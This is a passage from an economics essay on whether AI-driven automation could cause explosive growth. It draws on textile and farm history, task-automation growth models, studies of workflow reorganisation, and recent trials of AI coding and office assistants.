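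The American cotton industry followed the pattern in the last column for about a century. Bessen found that output per worker there rose nearly 30-fold, which means that machines removed about 97 per cent of the labour in each yard of cloth. Sales grew so much that the mills still needed more than three times as many workers. Lebergott's series has about 55,000 wage earners in cotton textiles in 1830, 175,000 in 1880 and 450,000 in 1920.

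By 1960 there were only 300,000 American mill workers. Bessen attributes the decline to customers by then having most of the cloth they wanted. Lebergott also points to competition from newly industrialising countries and from new fibres. That competition would have reduced American mill employment even if demand for cloth had kept growing, so the date at which employment turned down can't be used alone to tell when customers had enough.

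Handloom weavers had some good years, which ended when machines took over weaving. If AI follows the same course, people who do the steps next to an automated one may be in great demand for a while. A boom in hiring people to check AI's work, for example, would not rule out AI learning to do the checking later.

### How displaced workers moved

American farming lost nearly 6 million workers between 1910 and 1960. Over the same period, manufacturing gained almost 9 million and wholesale and retail trade gained about as many. Manufacturing's share of the labour force barely changed, because the labour force almost doubled. Deming and colleagues find that blue-collar work employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1880 and still did in 1960. The occupations whose share grew were mostly in offices, shops, schools and hospitals. Professional jobs, including managers, teachers and engineers,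 rose from under 10 per cent of all jobs in 1880 to about 45 per cent in 2024.

Some of the new work came to the countryside. *Spatial Structural Change*, by Eckert and Peters, reports that wages and industry grew faster in rural America than elsewhere between 1880 and 1920 because rural areas adopted technologies that cities already used. A farm labourer could sometimes switch to factory work without moving far. British spinners often could not, because the factory districts had too little new work to replace what the spinners had lost, and many of them lived outside those districts.

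Even now, people who leave farming don't always take another job. *Structural Change and Jobless Development* covers 48 mostly developing economies between 1990 and 2018, and finds that the share of the population in work tends to fall as the share working in agriculture falls. The fall may not mean people can't find jobs, since some families can afford to have fewer members working as they get richer. But it is a reason to doubt models in which every displaced worker moves to another task.

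Much of the move out of farming happened between generations. Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo, in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, find that new generations entering the labour market account for nearly half of the worldwide fall in farm employment in the twentieth century. They attribute this to increased schooling, which led young people to take other jobs from the start, while many of their parents stayed on the farm.

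An occupation can shrink through retirement alone only if it shrinks slowly. If a working life lasts 40 years, about 2.5 per cent of workers retire each year, so an occupation can shrink at that rate without anyone changing jobs, as long as young people take other work. The number of American farm workers fell more slowly than that, by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1930 and 1960. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, machines take over about 14 per cent of the remaining human work during 2029. Retirement could absorb less than a fifth of that, and most of the people affected would have to learn new work mid-career.

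## Why past automation left growth near two per cent

In 1800 about three quarters of American workers farmed. Machines have since taken over most of their tasks, along with most spinning and weaving. Yet income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, with no lasting acceleration. This is the strongest historical evidence against the idea that partial automation leads to explosive growth.

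Computing has improved rapidly without the wider economy growing any faster. Benjamin Jones notes that the number of calculations a given sum can buy has risen by over 30 per cent a year. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, total factor productivity in the American computer and electronics industry grew by 12.8 per cent a year between 1987 and 2017, which multiplied it about 47-fold. Conversable Economist suggests that someone in 1970 who learned that computing power was about to become 100 million times cheaper might have thought mass redundancy likelier than another half-century of 2 per cent growth.

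Growth has varied around its long-run average. Output per hour grew by 2.3 per cent a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown by 1.6 per cent a year since, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine*, an article by the technology think tank ITIF (2025). In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2023) adds that rising education and rising investment in research have supported growth since the 1950s, and that neither can rise forever. Without these increases in education and research, automation might have produced less than 2 per cent growth.

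### Clancy's arithmetic

Clancy explains the steady growth by adding numbers to his example of research in which no task can be skipped. The economy initially grows by 2 per cent a year. Because innovation gets harder, each task needs 1 per cent more hours of work every year. Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, and the people who did them retrain for the tasks still done by humans.

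Suppose 1,000 inventors start with 100 tasks, so that ten people work on each. A year later, automation has taken over one task, leaving 10.1 people on each of the other 99. But each remaining task now needs 1 per cent more work, so it takes as long as before and growth stays at 2 per cent.

If machines take over 5 per cent of the tasks instead, the remaining 95 have 10.5 people each. Research then runs about 4 per cent faster than the year before, and growth rises to 2.1 per cent. If machines take over 10 per cent of the tasks, research runs 10 per cent faster and growth reaches 2.2 per cent. These gains compound for as long as automation continues at that pace.

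How much growth rises depends on what makes research harder. In Clancy's example, the required work rises by 1 per cent every year, which may be reasonable while growth is 2 per cent. But if inventors use up the easy ideas as they go, faster progress would make research harder sooner. The table's last two columns therefore assume that each 1 per cent of progress raises the required work by 0.5 per cent, which matches Clancy's figure when growth is 2 per cent.

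| Remaining tasks automated per year | Growth after 20 years, work rises 1% a year | Growth after 50 years, work rises 1% a year | Growth after 20 years, work rises with progress | Growth after 50 years, work rises with progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 16% | 4.1% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 236% | 9.8% | 20% |

When the required work rises with progress, growth eventually settles at about twice the rate of automation. Steady automation then produces steady growth, even if the two 1 per cent figures don't happen to balance. Even if automation proceeds at 10 per cent a year, growth takes about two decades to reach double digits. But the model covers only research. Automating goods production at the same pace would raise output directly, so growth in the whole economy would accelerate sooner.

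Clancy's 1 per cent is also a convenient round number, not an estimate. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) quotes a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years, or increase it by 5.5 per cent a year, to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. If the number of researchers were fixed, automating 5 per cent of the remaining research tasks each year would not quite keep growth from falling. But the number of researchers has grown exponentially, so automation may have done less to sustain research than Clancy's example implies.

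### Measuring automation's part in past growth

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much automation contributed. Their accounting starts from the equation

productivity growth = b + s·d

Productivity here means total factor productivity. The term b covers people getting better at their tasks and any other improvement that helps all tasks equally. The gap d is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs, and s is the share of income that goes to machines and other capital. A wider gap raises growth only in proportion to s.

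Official statistics for American private business from 1950 to 2023 give productivity growth of 1.2 per cent a year and an average s of 0.35. To separate b from d, Jones and Tonetti first calculate labour's effective productivity from output per worker and workers' share of income, and find that it grew by 2.3 per cent a year. Automation added to this growth by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. The effect equals x/(1−σ), where x is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With x at 1.7 per cent and σ at 0.3, the effect is 2.4 percentage points.

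Subtracting 2.4 from 2.3 gives b = −0.1 per cent. The gap d must then account for all of the growth, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The smallest gap among the industries Jones and Tonetti studied is 3.2 points, in agriculture, so they conclude that the gap was at least 3 points everywhere.

These are minimum figures if the tasks that machines take over need at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks left to people. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, while walking and handling objects are easy for people and hard for machines. If machines took over tasks that needed little labour, the true gap could be smaller.

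No agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For the car industry, they told it to list 100 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do, and to estimate what percentage of each task machines did every ten years from 1957 to 2017. They then averaged the answers with equal weights. Using the same method for private business, they estimated that machines did about 33 per cent of tasks in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023.

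The instructions for the car industry also tell the model to consider "the fraction of farms" that have automated each task, apparently a leftover from the agricultural version. Nobody yet knows how much the estimates would vary from one run to the next, but Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to obtain margins of error.

### Freezing automation in 1950

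How much of past growth was due to automation also depends on what counts as its effect. If only the switch from a worker to a machine that costs the same counts, automation contributed nothing. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms. New firms contribute very little if companies like Apple and Google count as new only in their first year, but nearly everything if every firm founded since 1900 counts as new.

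Jones and Tonetti therefore also imagine that machines took over no new tasks after 1950. People and machines keep improving at their historical rates, but a better computer can do only what machines already did in 1950. People still type every letter and sell every air ticket. The tasks that machines do become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero, and further improvements in machines add little to growth.

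In this frozen economy, private business loses 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023. Productivity rises by about 12 per cent over the 73 years instead of 140 per cent. Automation can therefore be extremely important even when growth is steady, because the economy may have needed a constant supply of newly automated tasks just to keep growing at 2 per cent.

In agriculture, the same freeze removes only 28 per cent of productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti explain that capital's share of farm income was high, so it had further to fall, and that machines' advantage over people grew more slowly there than elsewhere. Another possible reason, based on their figures, is that up to 1.5 points of farming's 3.3 per cent annual productivity growth came from people and other sources, which the freeze doesn't affect. Farmers would also have kept the tractors they already had, which supplied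 nearly nine tenths of pulling power on American farms by 1950.

As σ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss in private business rises from 57 to 134 per cent, but the loss in agriculture rises only from 22 to 39 per cent. A loss above 100 per cent means productivity would have fallen.

The measure of automation matters even more. Halving ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation cuts the minimum gap in private business to 0.1 points and largely removes the evidence that automation drove most growth.

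Jones and Tonetti have also revised their figures. In January 2026, they put the gap at 5 points or more and found that the freeze removed "essentially all" productivity growth. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a seminar Jones and Tonetti gave in February, reports that automation accounts for around half of past economic growth. The figures of 3 points and 87 per cent date from March.

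The thought experiment also assumes that inventors would have improved machines at the same rate in the frozen economy. If they couldn't automate new tasks, many would probably have worked on products or people's tools instead, so the loss might have been smaller. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would presumably shift.

### Whether AI would break the pattern

Besiroglu responds to the historical argument that earlier machines were narrow and depended on scarce human ingenuity, whereas investment can buy the computing power that extends what AI can do. Mill owners could buy more looms, but automating sewing still required someone to invent a way to do it. Besiroglu also expects AI to require fewer changes to existing work.

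Clancy doubts that this difference is enough, since American spending on research has grown enormously since 1900 without speeding up growth. Jones and Tonetti's estimates support him. They find that private business has automated about 2 per cent of its remaining tasks each year since 1950, and that the pace slowed slightly after 2000 despite cheap computers. In the software industry, however, the pace has risen substantially.

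Clancy also notes that the computing power used to train AI had grown enormously in the decade before the debate, without any visible effect on economic growth. This is weaker evidence, because AI did very little of the economy's work in 2023. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI was involved in only 1.4 per cent of work even in mid-2026.

Besiroglu's other reply is that electricity, industrial chemistry and computers never substituted perfectly for people, so the economy still depended on a workforce that grew slowly. If AI could do everything a worker does, investment could expand the workforce. The last 150 years are not a direct test of this, because people remained essential throughout.

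### Growth over ten thousand years

Growth has accelerated over the much longer run. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) cites estimates that growth in world output first passed 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took over 6,000 years and the next about 500. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30 per cent within a few decades. Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to data going back to 10,000 BCE that reaches infinite output in 2047.

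Davidson relies on a feedback between population and ideas as well as on the curve. For most of history, better farming and other inventions allowed more people to survive, and more people produced more ideas. Around 1880, families in the richest countries began having fewer children as incomes rose. Extra output no longer led to extra people, and growth soon stopped accelerating. AI systems that could replace people in production and research would restore the feedback, because extra output could pay for more AI systems.

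If this explanation is right, the steady growth since 1870 reflects a limit on population that wouldn't apply to AI workers. But estimates of ancient output are poor, so a curve that fits them can't confirm the explanation. Davidson gives more weight to the recent trend when forecasting the near future, and to the longer trend when forecasting over longer periods.

Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, accepts that growth accelerated. American income per person is now about 100 times what people need to survive, and at 2 per cent a year a hundredfold rise takes only about 230 years. Growth must have been far slower for most of history, because otherwise earlier generations would have had too little to survive. But growth may have risen in a single step in the nineteenth century instead of gradually over thousands of years, which would be a poor basis for predicting another rise.

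He also objects to comparing growth rates by their ratio. Growth of 3 per cent is ten times 0.3 per cent, but it is 100 times 0.03 per cent. Another hundredfold rise would mean growth of 300 per cent a year, and if ancient growth was zero, the ratio is infinite. The increase in percentage points hardly depends on the ancient figure, since growth rose by about 3 points from any of these starting rates. History therefore shows that growth can rise by about 3 points, and contains nothing like a rise of 30. (He means growth at the technological frontier. Countries catching up with richer ones have risen by more.)

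Davidson replies by imagining two economists in 1600. One points out growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent, so another tenfold rise is possible. The other says history shows only that growth can rise by about 0.3 percentage points. The first economist turned out to be right. Davidson also suggests using only growth rates that lasted while world output doubled several times, which would exclude arbitrarily low starting figures.

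The example shows that the largest past increase is not an upper limit on the next one. It doesn't show that tenfold increases are normal, because Davidson chose a year that came before one. An economist who used the same reasoning in 1900 to predict 30 per cent growth would have been wrong so far.

Evidence suggests that growth has occasionally increased, though by less than tenfold. The economist Thomas Philippon finds that productivity usually rises by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. This amount increased in Britain in the late seventeenth century and around 1830, and in the United States around 1930, after electrification. If AI had a similar effect, growth would speed up for a while and then slow as the same yearly gain became a smaller fraction of a larger total.

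Past growth is good evidence that automating about 2 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year doesn't cause explosive growth as long as displaced workers keep finding other work. It isn't evidence of what would happen at 10 per cent a year, because no whole economy has automated that fast. Benjamin Jones finds a decade of 30 per cent growth more plausible than growth continuing at that rate. In 2023, Clancy and Besiroglu agreed that past automation had left growth steady, but disagreed about whether AI that could do most or all human work would cause explosive growth. Clancy put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent, and Besiroglu put it at 65 per cent.

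## Whether AI must fit existing workflows

To automate 10 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year, an economy needs capable machines and firms that hand tasks over at that pace. With earlier technologies, firms often had to rearrange the work first. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu says that past technologies automated small segments of production and required "numerous expensive synchronized changes across the economy". AI that could do everything a person can do might take over many tasks at once, with fewer changes to existing processes.

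In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner describes an AI system that could serve as a "drop-in remote worker". A company would introduce it to its documents and colleagues as it would a new employee, then give it projects that take a person weeks. Aschenbrenner expects less capable AI to need "tons of schlep", meaning tedious work to change workflows and connect AI to them. If that work takes longer than inventing the drop-in worker, AI's economic value would jump, which he compares to a sonic boom, as firms go from using AI very little to giving it whole jobs.

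Neither writer claims that only a drop-in AI worker could make growth explode, but the claim seems to follow from two premises:

1. Growth explodes only if machines take over a large share of tasks within a few years.
2. Firms need decades to reorganise their work around a new technology.

If both hold, AI that requires reorganisation will spread too slowly to drive explosive growth, so only AI that can do jobs as they now exist could drive it. The argument also depends on such AI producing most of the gain without any reorganisation.

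The first premise, the argument from speed, holds as long as automation is partial, so the argument depends mostly on how long reorganisation takes and how much of the gain from automation requires it.

### Speeding up one step

The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen, in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, imagines a job with ten steps that each take a tenth of the time. If AI doubles an employee's speed on one step, that step takes 5 per cent of the original time instead of 10, so the whole job takes 95 per cent as long as before. In general, if steps that account for a fraction f of the time become k times as fast, the share of time saved is

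f·(1 − 1/k)

| Steps that AI speeds up | Time saved if twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| 5 of 10 | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| 9 of 10 | 45% | 81% | 90% |

Better AI for the same step can never save more than 10 per cent. Large savings require AI to do most of the steps.

Real jobs also include waiting. Suppose a case has ten steps of an hour each, and the company passes files on in batches, so a file waits four hours between steps. The case then takes 46 hours, including 36 of waiting. If AI does nine of the steps instantly but the company keeps the batches, the case still takes 37 hours. If the company instead runs the automated steps back to back, and a file waits only for the one remaining person, the case takes about 5 hours.

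The company saves nine hours of labour per case either way, and output per worker depends mostly on that saving in the production of goods and services. Elapsed time matters more in research, where each result may determine the next experiment.

Labour saved in small pieces is also hard to use. If AI saves each of twenty employees two hours of a 40-hour week, the firm gains the equivalent of one full-time worker, but nobody is free to take on another job. To free somebody, the firm has to divide that person's remaining work among the other nineteen. Task models usually assume that displaced workers move to other tasks, but inside a firm that requires some workflow redesign.

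### Electric motors in old factories

The best-known case for redesign is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, yet in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. By 1920 they supplied about half.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners spread the work over several floors to keep the shafts short. The shafts kept turning even when only a few machines were in use. Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left the shafts in place.

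In later factories, each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and move into lighter single-storey buildings. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year between 1909 and 1919 and by more than 5 per cent a year in the following decade. David found that industries' growing use of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration.

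The delay had other causes besides reorganisation. Many steam-powered factories still worked well, so replacing them early would have wasted money, and electricity was more expensive before power companies grew. Fast-growing industries, such as tobacco and electrical machinery, were building new plants anyway and could design them around electric motors.

The large motor that turned the old shafts was a drop-in technology, and it brought fairly small gains. But power made up only a few per cent of a typical factory's costs, so even free power would have saved little without a new layout. A drop-in AI worker would replace labour, which costs far more. On Jones and Tonetti's assumptions, pay for cognitive work is about a third of GDP. The motor's history is therefore good evidence that redesign adds a lot to a new technology's value, but weaker evidence that AI would achieve little without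 it.

### Why the gains come late

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson's *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) explains how reorganisation can make productivity appear to fall before it rises. Suppose a firm with 100 employees takes ten of them off their usual work for a year to rebuild its processes. It sells 10 per cent less, and national statistics mostly don't count a better process as an investment, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. The next year all 100 do their usual work and produce 30 per cent more than they did originally. Measured productivity rises from 90 per cent of its original level to 130 per cent, an increase of 44 per cent in one year.

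If statisticians had counted the new process as an investment worth what it cost, productivity would have stayed flat for a year and then risen by 30 per cent. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that counting the hidden investments that accompany computer hardware and software would put American total factor productivity 15.9 per cent above its official level at the end of 2017.

The J-curve implies that early statistics understate a new technology's effect and later ones overstate it. The eventual gain need not be large, because some firms may rebuild their processes and get little in return.

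Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb give another reason for delay in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (2021). They treat AI as a tool for prediction, and point out that better predictions make decisions vary more. A restaurant that always ordered 100 kilograms of vegetables a week might, with better forecasts of demand, order 60 one week and 140 the next. It would waste less food, but its supplier would need spare stock and a more flexible delivery schedule. If the supplier couldn't adjust, the forecast would be worth much less.

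If an organisation divides its work into modules that depend little on one another, one module can adopt AI without disrupting the others, but the organisation loses some of the benefits of close coordination. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb find that where people can coordinate their decisions, AI may do better as part of a redesigned system than as a replacement for single tasks.

A drop-in AI system that does the same work as the employee it replaces, at the same pace and in the same format, doesn't require other departments to change, but its main benefit is a lower wage bill. If it works a hundred times faster or makes better decisions, the departments that receive its work have to change before the firm gets the full benefit.

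### AI tools in unchanged workflows

In a large trial of an AI assistant, workers changed the parts of their work that they could change on their own. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 office workers at 66 firms for six months. A randomly chosen half received a Microsoft assistant inside the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. Three of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft.

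Dillon and colleagues report that workers who used the assistant in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 31 per cent. The average saving among everyone who received it, including people who hardly used it, was 1.3 hours, or about 3 per cent of a 40-hour week. Workers with the assistant also finished documents somewhat faster. Time in meetings didn't change significantly, probably because one person with a new tool can't shorten a meeting that ten people attend. A later version of the study finds no change in the amount or mix of tasks that workers did.

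The trial tested an assistant in its first year on the market, and current AI agents can do much more. The trial also gave the tool to individuals rather than whole teams, so it provides little evidence about what happens when everyone in a department has AI and can agree to work differently.

Software development is a better test of recent AI. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) follow more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compare each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Their data cover three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

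| Stage of the work | Output after adopting AI, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Developers made 180 per cent more commits but only 30 per cent more releases. Demirer and colleagues calculate that this pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

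Releases are an imperfect measure of output, since a team can put twice as much into each monthly version without releasing more often. Data from four app marketplaces partly address this problem. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need more time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses.

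The elasticity of 0.25 describes teams in which people still reviewed most changes and decided what to release. If AI took over those stages, output could rise much further even if the elasticity between stages stayed the same.

### A company that rebuilt code review

One software company has already partly automated code review. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month before the order and 44.3 by April 2026, a 2.09-fold rise.

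He and colleagues estimate how much of this AI caused by comparing the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is a 46 per cent gain at April 2026 usage levels. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at about the same time and may or may not be due to AI. Two stricter methods give an average effect of adoption of only 14 to 18 per cent, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

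The median pull request nearly doubled in size, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But review became a bottleneck because the company's total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check.

The company responded by changing the workflow. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality did not fall sharply. However, this measure misses many defects and is weak evidence of how easy the code will be to maintain.

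Automated code review may not always relieve the pressure of having too many changes to check. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews with developers, finds no evidence that using AI for review eliminates this problem. Its data can't establish cause and effect, because teams with too much to review may be the ones that turn to AI.

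At He and colleagues' company, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 per cent in collections of code started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, an increase too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer code also uses more modern technology, so age may not be the reason for the difference. Still, the difference resembles the one between new and old factories when electric motors were being adopted.

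This case counts against the premise that reorganisation takes decades, because the company changed how it wrote and reviewed code in less than a year. But conditions there were unusually favourable. Developers had no limit on their use of AI tools, and the average developer's monthly spending on one of them rose from $42 to $856 in nine months. Changing how software developers check one another's work is also much easier than moving the machines in a factory.

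### Firms that learned how others reorganised

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports the closest thing to a direct test of redesign, a randomised trial with 515 startups in a three-month online programme. Nielsen describes the design in detail. Every firm received about $25,000 in credits for AI services and a three-hour technical lesson each week. The groups differed only in what they studied in a weekly one-hour workshop. Half of the firms studied how other startups had reorganised production around AI, while the control group studied standard lessons in entrepreneurship.

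One case study describes a startup that automates the collection of unpaid invoices. Clerks usually do this in eight steps, moving information between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. The startup had AI do the whole sequence and pass only the unusual cases to people, rather than help the clerks write emails faster.

| Outcome | Firms that studied reorganisation, compared with the control group |
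|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 44% more (8.8 against 6.1) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as much |
| Demand for outside capital | 39.5% lower |
| Demand for labour | No change |

The revenue figure is large, but the median firm had four people, and Buteau notes in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that only about a third had any revenue at the start. The largest gains went to the top tenth of firms. One startup built an automated system for preparing bids and went from no revenue to $40,000 in ten weeks, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. When most firms sell little, a few successes like this can nearly double the group's average. Some of the revenue may also have been taken from competitors, which adds nothing to GDP.

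Nielsen concludes that profiting from AI means redesigning workflows rather than speeding up tasks. The trial supports a narrower claim, because both groups could use AI however they liked. Kim, Kim and Koning therefore measured the value of learning how others had reorganised, not the difference between redesigned and unchanged workflows. A firm of four people also has few established workflows to change.

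Large companies appear to be moving more slowly. For *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than twenty of them in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing, and describe the changes so far as the start of a "decades-long journey". The most mature AI projects usually dealt with a problem the company was trying to solve before generative AI arrived. They also combined AI with other technologies and often needed support from experts in the process. Workers increasingly supervised a task instead of doing it, much as machinists came to oversee computer-controlled mills.

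Simply reassigning tasks among workers may bring only a modest gain. Rinehart (2026), in *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace*, cites a study of employees at Slovakia's central bank, some of whom gained more from AI than others. In a simulation, moving them to the tasks where AI helped them most raised total output by just over 7 per cent. This is a useful but one-off gain, far smaller than the change in manufacturing after 1919.

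### Whether reorganisation has to be slow

A single firm can often change quickly. Ford introduced the moving assembly line in 1913 and within roughly a year cut the labour needed to assemble a chassis from about twelve and a half hours to an hour and a half. An economy takes longer because firms start at different times. If reorganising around AI triples each firm's output per worker, average growth from this source is 3.7 per cent a year when firms take 30 years to reorganise, from first to last, and 14.7 per cent when they take eight.

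AI could shorten the wait by doing some of the redesigning itself, as Besiroglu expects. Aschenbrenner goes further and expects automated AI engineers to remove all remaining bottlenecks to full automation.

The startup trial gives some reason for optimism. Firms found many more uses for AI after a few hours of case studies, so they had partly lacked information, which a good AI adviser could supply cheaply. But the control group also had access to leading AI models and still found fewer uses. At least at the time, access to a capable model wasn't enough to make a firm search widely for ways to use it.

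An organization that finds a better process still has to approve the plan, negotiate with staff, move records out of old systems and keep serving customers during the change. Besiroglu argues that researchers with vastly more cognitive effort could run many experiments at once instead of one after another. A retailer with a thousand shops could similarly try fifty layouts in a month. A hospital merging two departments can't test fifty versions of the merger in parallel, though it could simulate some.

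New firms can avoid much of this because they have no old process to replace. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compare startups built around AI with other startups of the same age and industry. The AI-based firms have 25 per cent fewer employees, flatter hierarchies and about 15 per cent lower shares of managers and entry-level workers. Investors value them about as highly as the others, or roughly a third more per employee. Enthusiasm for AI may have raised these valuations, however, since they reflect what investors hope a firm will earn.

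To transform the economy, such firms would also have to grow fast. Going from 1 per cent of national output to half of it in ten years would require them to grow by 58 per cent a year relative to the rest of the economy. Over thirty years, 17 per cent a year would be enough. Software firms can sometimes grow at the faster rate for a while, but firms that need hospitals, warehouses or power stations would find it much harder. Existing companies could also buy the successful newcomers or copy them.

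### Why AI is not like a million new workers

Moll and Imas say that AI is different from dropping a million new workers into the economy, and expect it to affect growth with "long and variable lags", a phrase from Milton Friedman's work on monetary policy. The opposing argument is that a drop-in AI worker resembles an extra employee, and economies absorb new employees all the time without redesigning every firm.

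One difference is that new human workers can spread across all kinds of jobs. For a single million the distinction would hardly matter, because the American labour force is about 170 million, but it matters a great deal at the scale that explosive growth requires. Suppose the economy doubled its workforce with people who spread evenly over all jobs. With the existing stock of machines and an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3, output would rise by 39 per cent. If it added the same number of AI workers who could do only desk work, and nobody changed jobs, output would rise by 17 per cent. (Both figures assume that half of all labour is cognitive.)

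New employees also learn things that nobody has written down. Clancy notes that many jobs are hard to turn into data a machine can use, so an AI system with a robot body might have to learn a trade at the pace of a human apprentice. It could then share what it had learned with every copy of itself, so the delay would matter much less for common jobs than for rare ones. Licensing rules can also keep AI out of an existing job, even if it could do the work well.

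Even optimistic accounts of today's AI often describe a smaller, reorganised team. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Jason Furman (2026), who ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers with a staff of about 35, believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did then. Those ten would have to divide the work differently and check what AI produced, rather than have AI take over the other 25 jobs unchanged. This is one former manager's judgement, and many of Furman's friends and former colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version of the claim. Furman also distinguishes reproducing the council's past work from deciding what it should do in future.

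### The size of the gain and its timing

How well AI fits existing jobs probably affects when most gains arrive more than how large they eventually are. Firms that can't fit AI into their current workflows have a strong incentive to change them, and if they don't, new competitors will build workflows that suit AI. Electric motors eventually transformed manufacturing even though they fit poorly into old factories.

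RAND, a research organisation, compares a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them completely. By 2045, the second world's economy is three times as large as the first's. But AI also does more of the work in the second world, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of requiring AI to fit existing workflows.

Explosive growth, though, depends on when the gains arrive, and even a perfect drop-in AI worker wouldn't remove the need for reorganisation. Suppose AI does all cognitive work at practically no cost, as in Jones and Tonetti's example, and fits into firms as they now operate. The table shows how much the resulting rise in output would add to average yearly growth if it were spread over different periods.

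| Years the change takes | σ = 0.3, workers idle | σ = 0.3, workers move and machines double | σ = 0.5, workers idle | σ = 0.5, workers move and machines double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5% | 19% | 8.4% | 25% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 9.1% | 4.1% | 12% |
| 30 | 0.6% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 3.7% |

If AI could fit into existing workflows and did every desk job within five years, it would raise growth by less than 10 percentage points unless the rest of the economy also changed. Hospitals, building firms and factories would have to find useful work for tens of millions of former office workers, train them and buy equipment for them. Fitting AI into existing jobs would spare offices much of the disruption, but most of the potential gain would still depend on how fast other industries could reorganise.

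Explosive growth thus doesn't strictly require drop-in AI. AI that doesn't fit existing jobs could still raise growth sharply if it also made reorganisation fast, and some firms can rebuild part of their work within a year, as the software company did. Drop-in AI would probably not be enough by itself while physical work still needed people. If robots could do that work too, output could keep growing without displaced workers having to change jobs, but manufacturers would first have to build the robots.

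## How fast tasks are being automated and whether output shows it

Until manufacturers can build capable robots in large numbers, AI will mostly automate work done on computers. METR, a research organisation, uses time horizons to track how well AI does such work. A system with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

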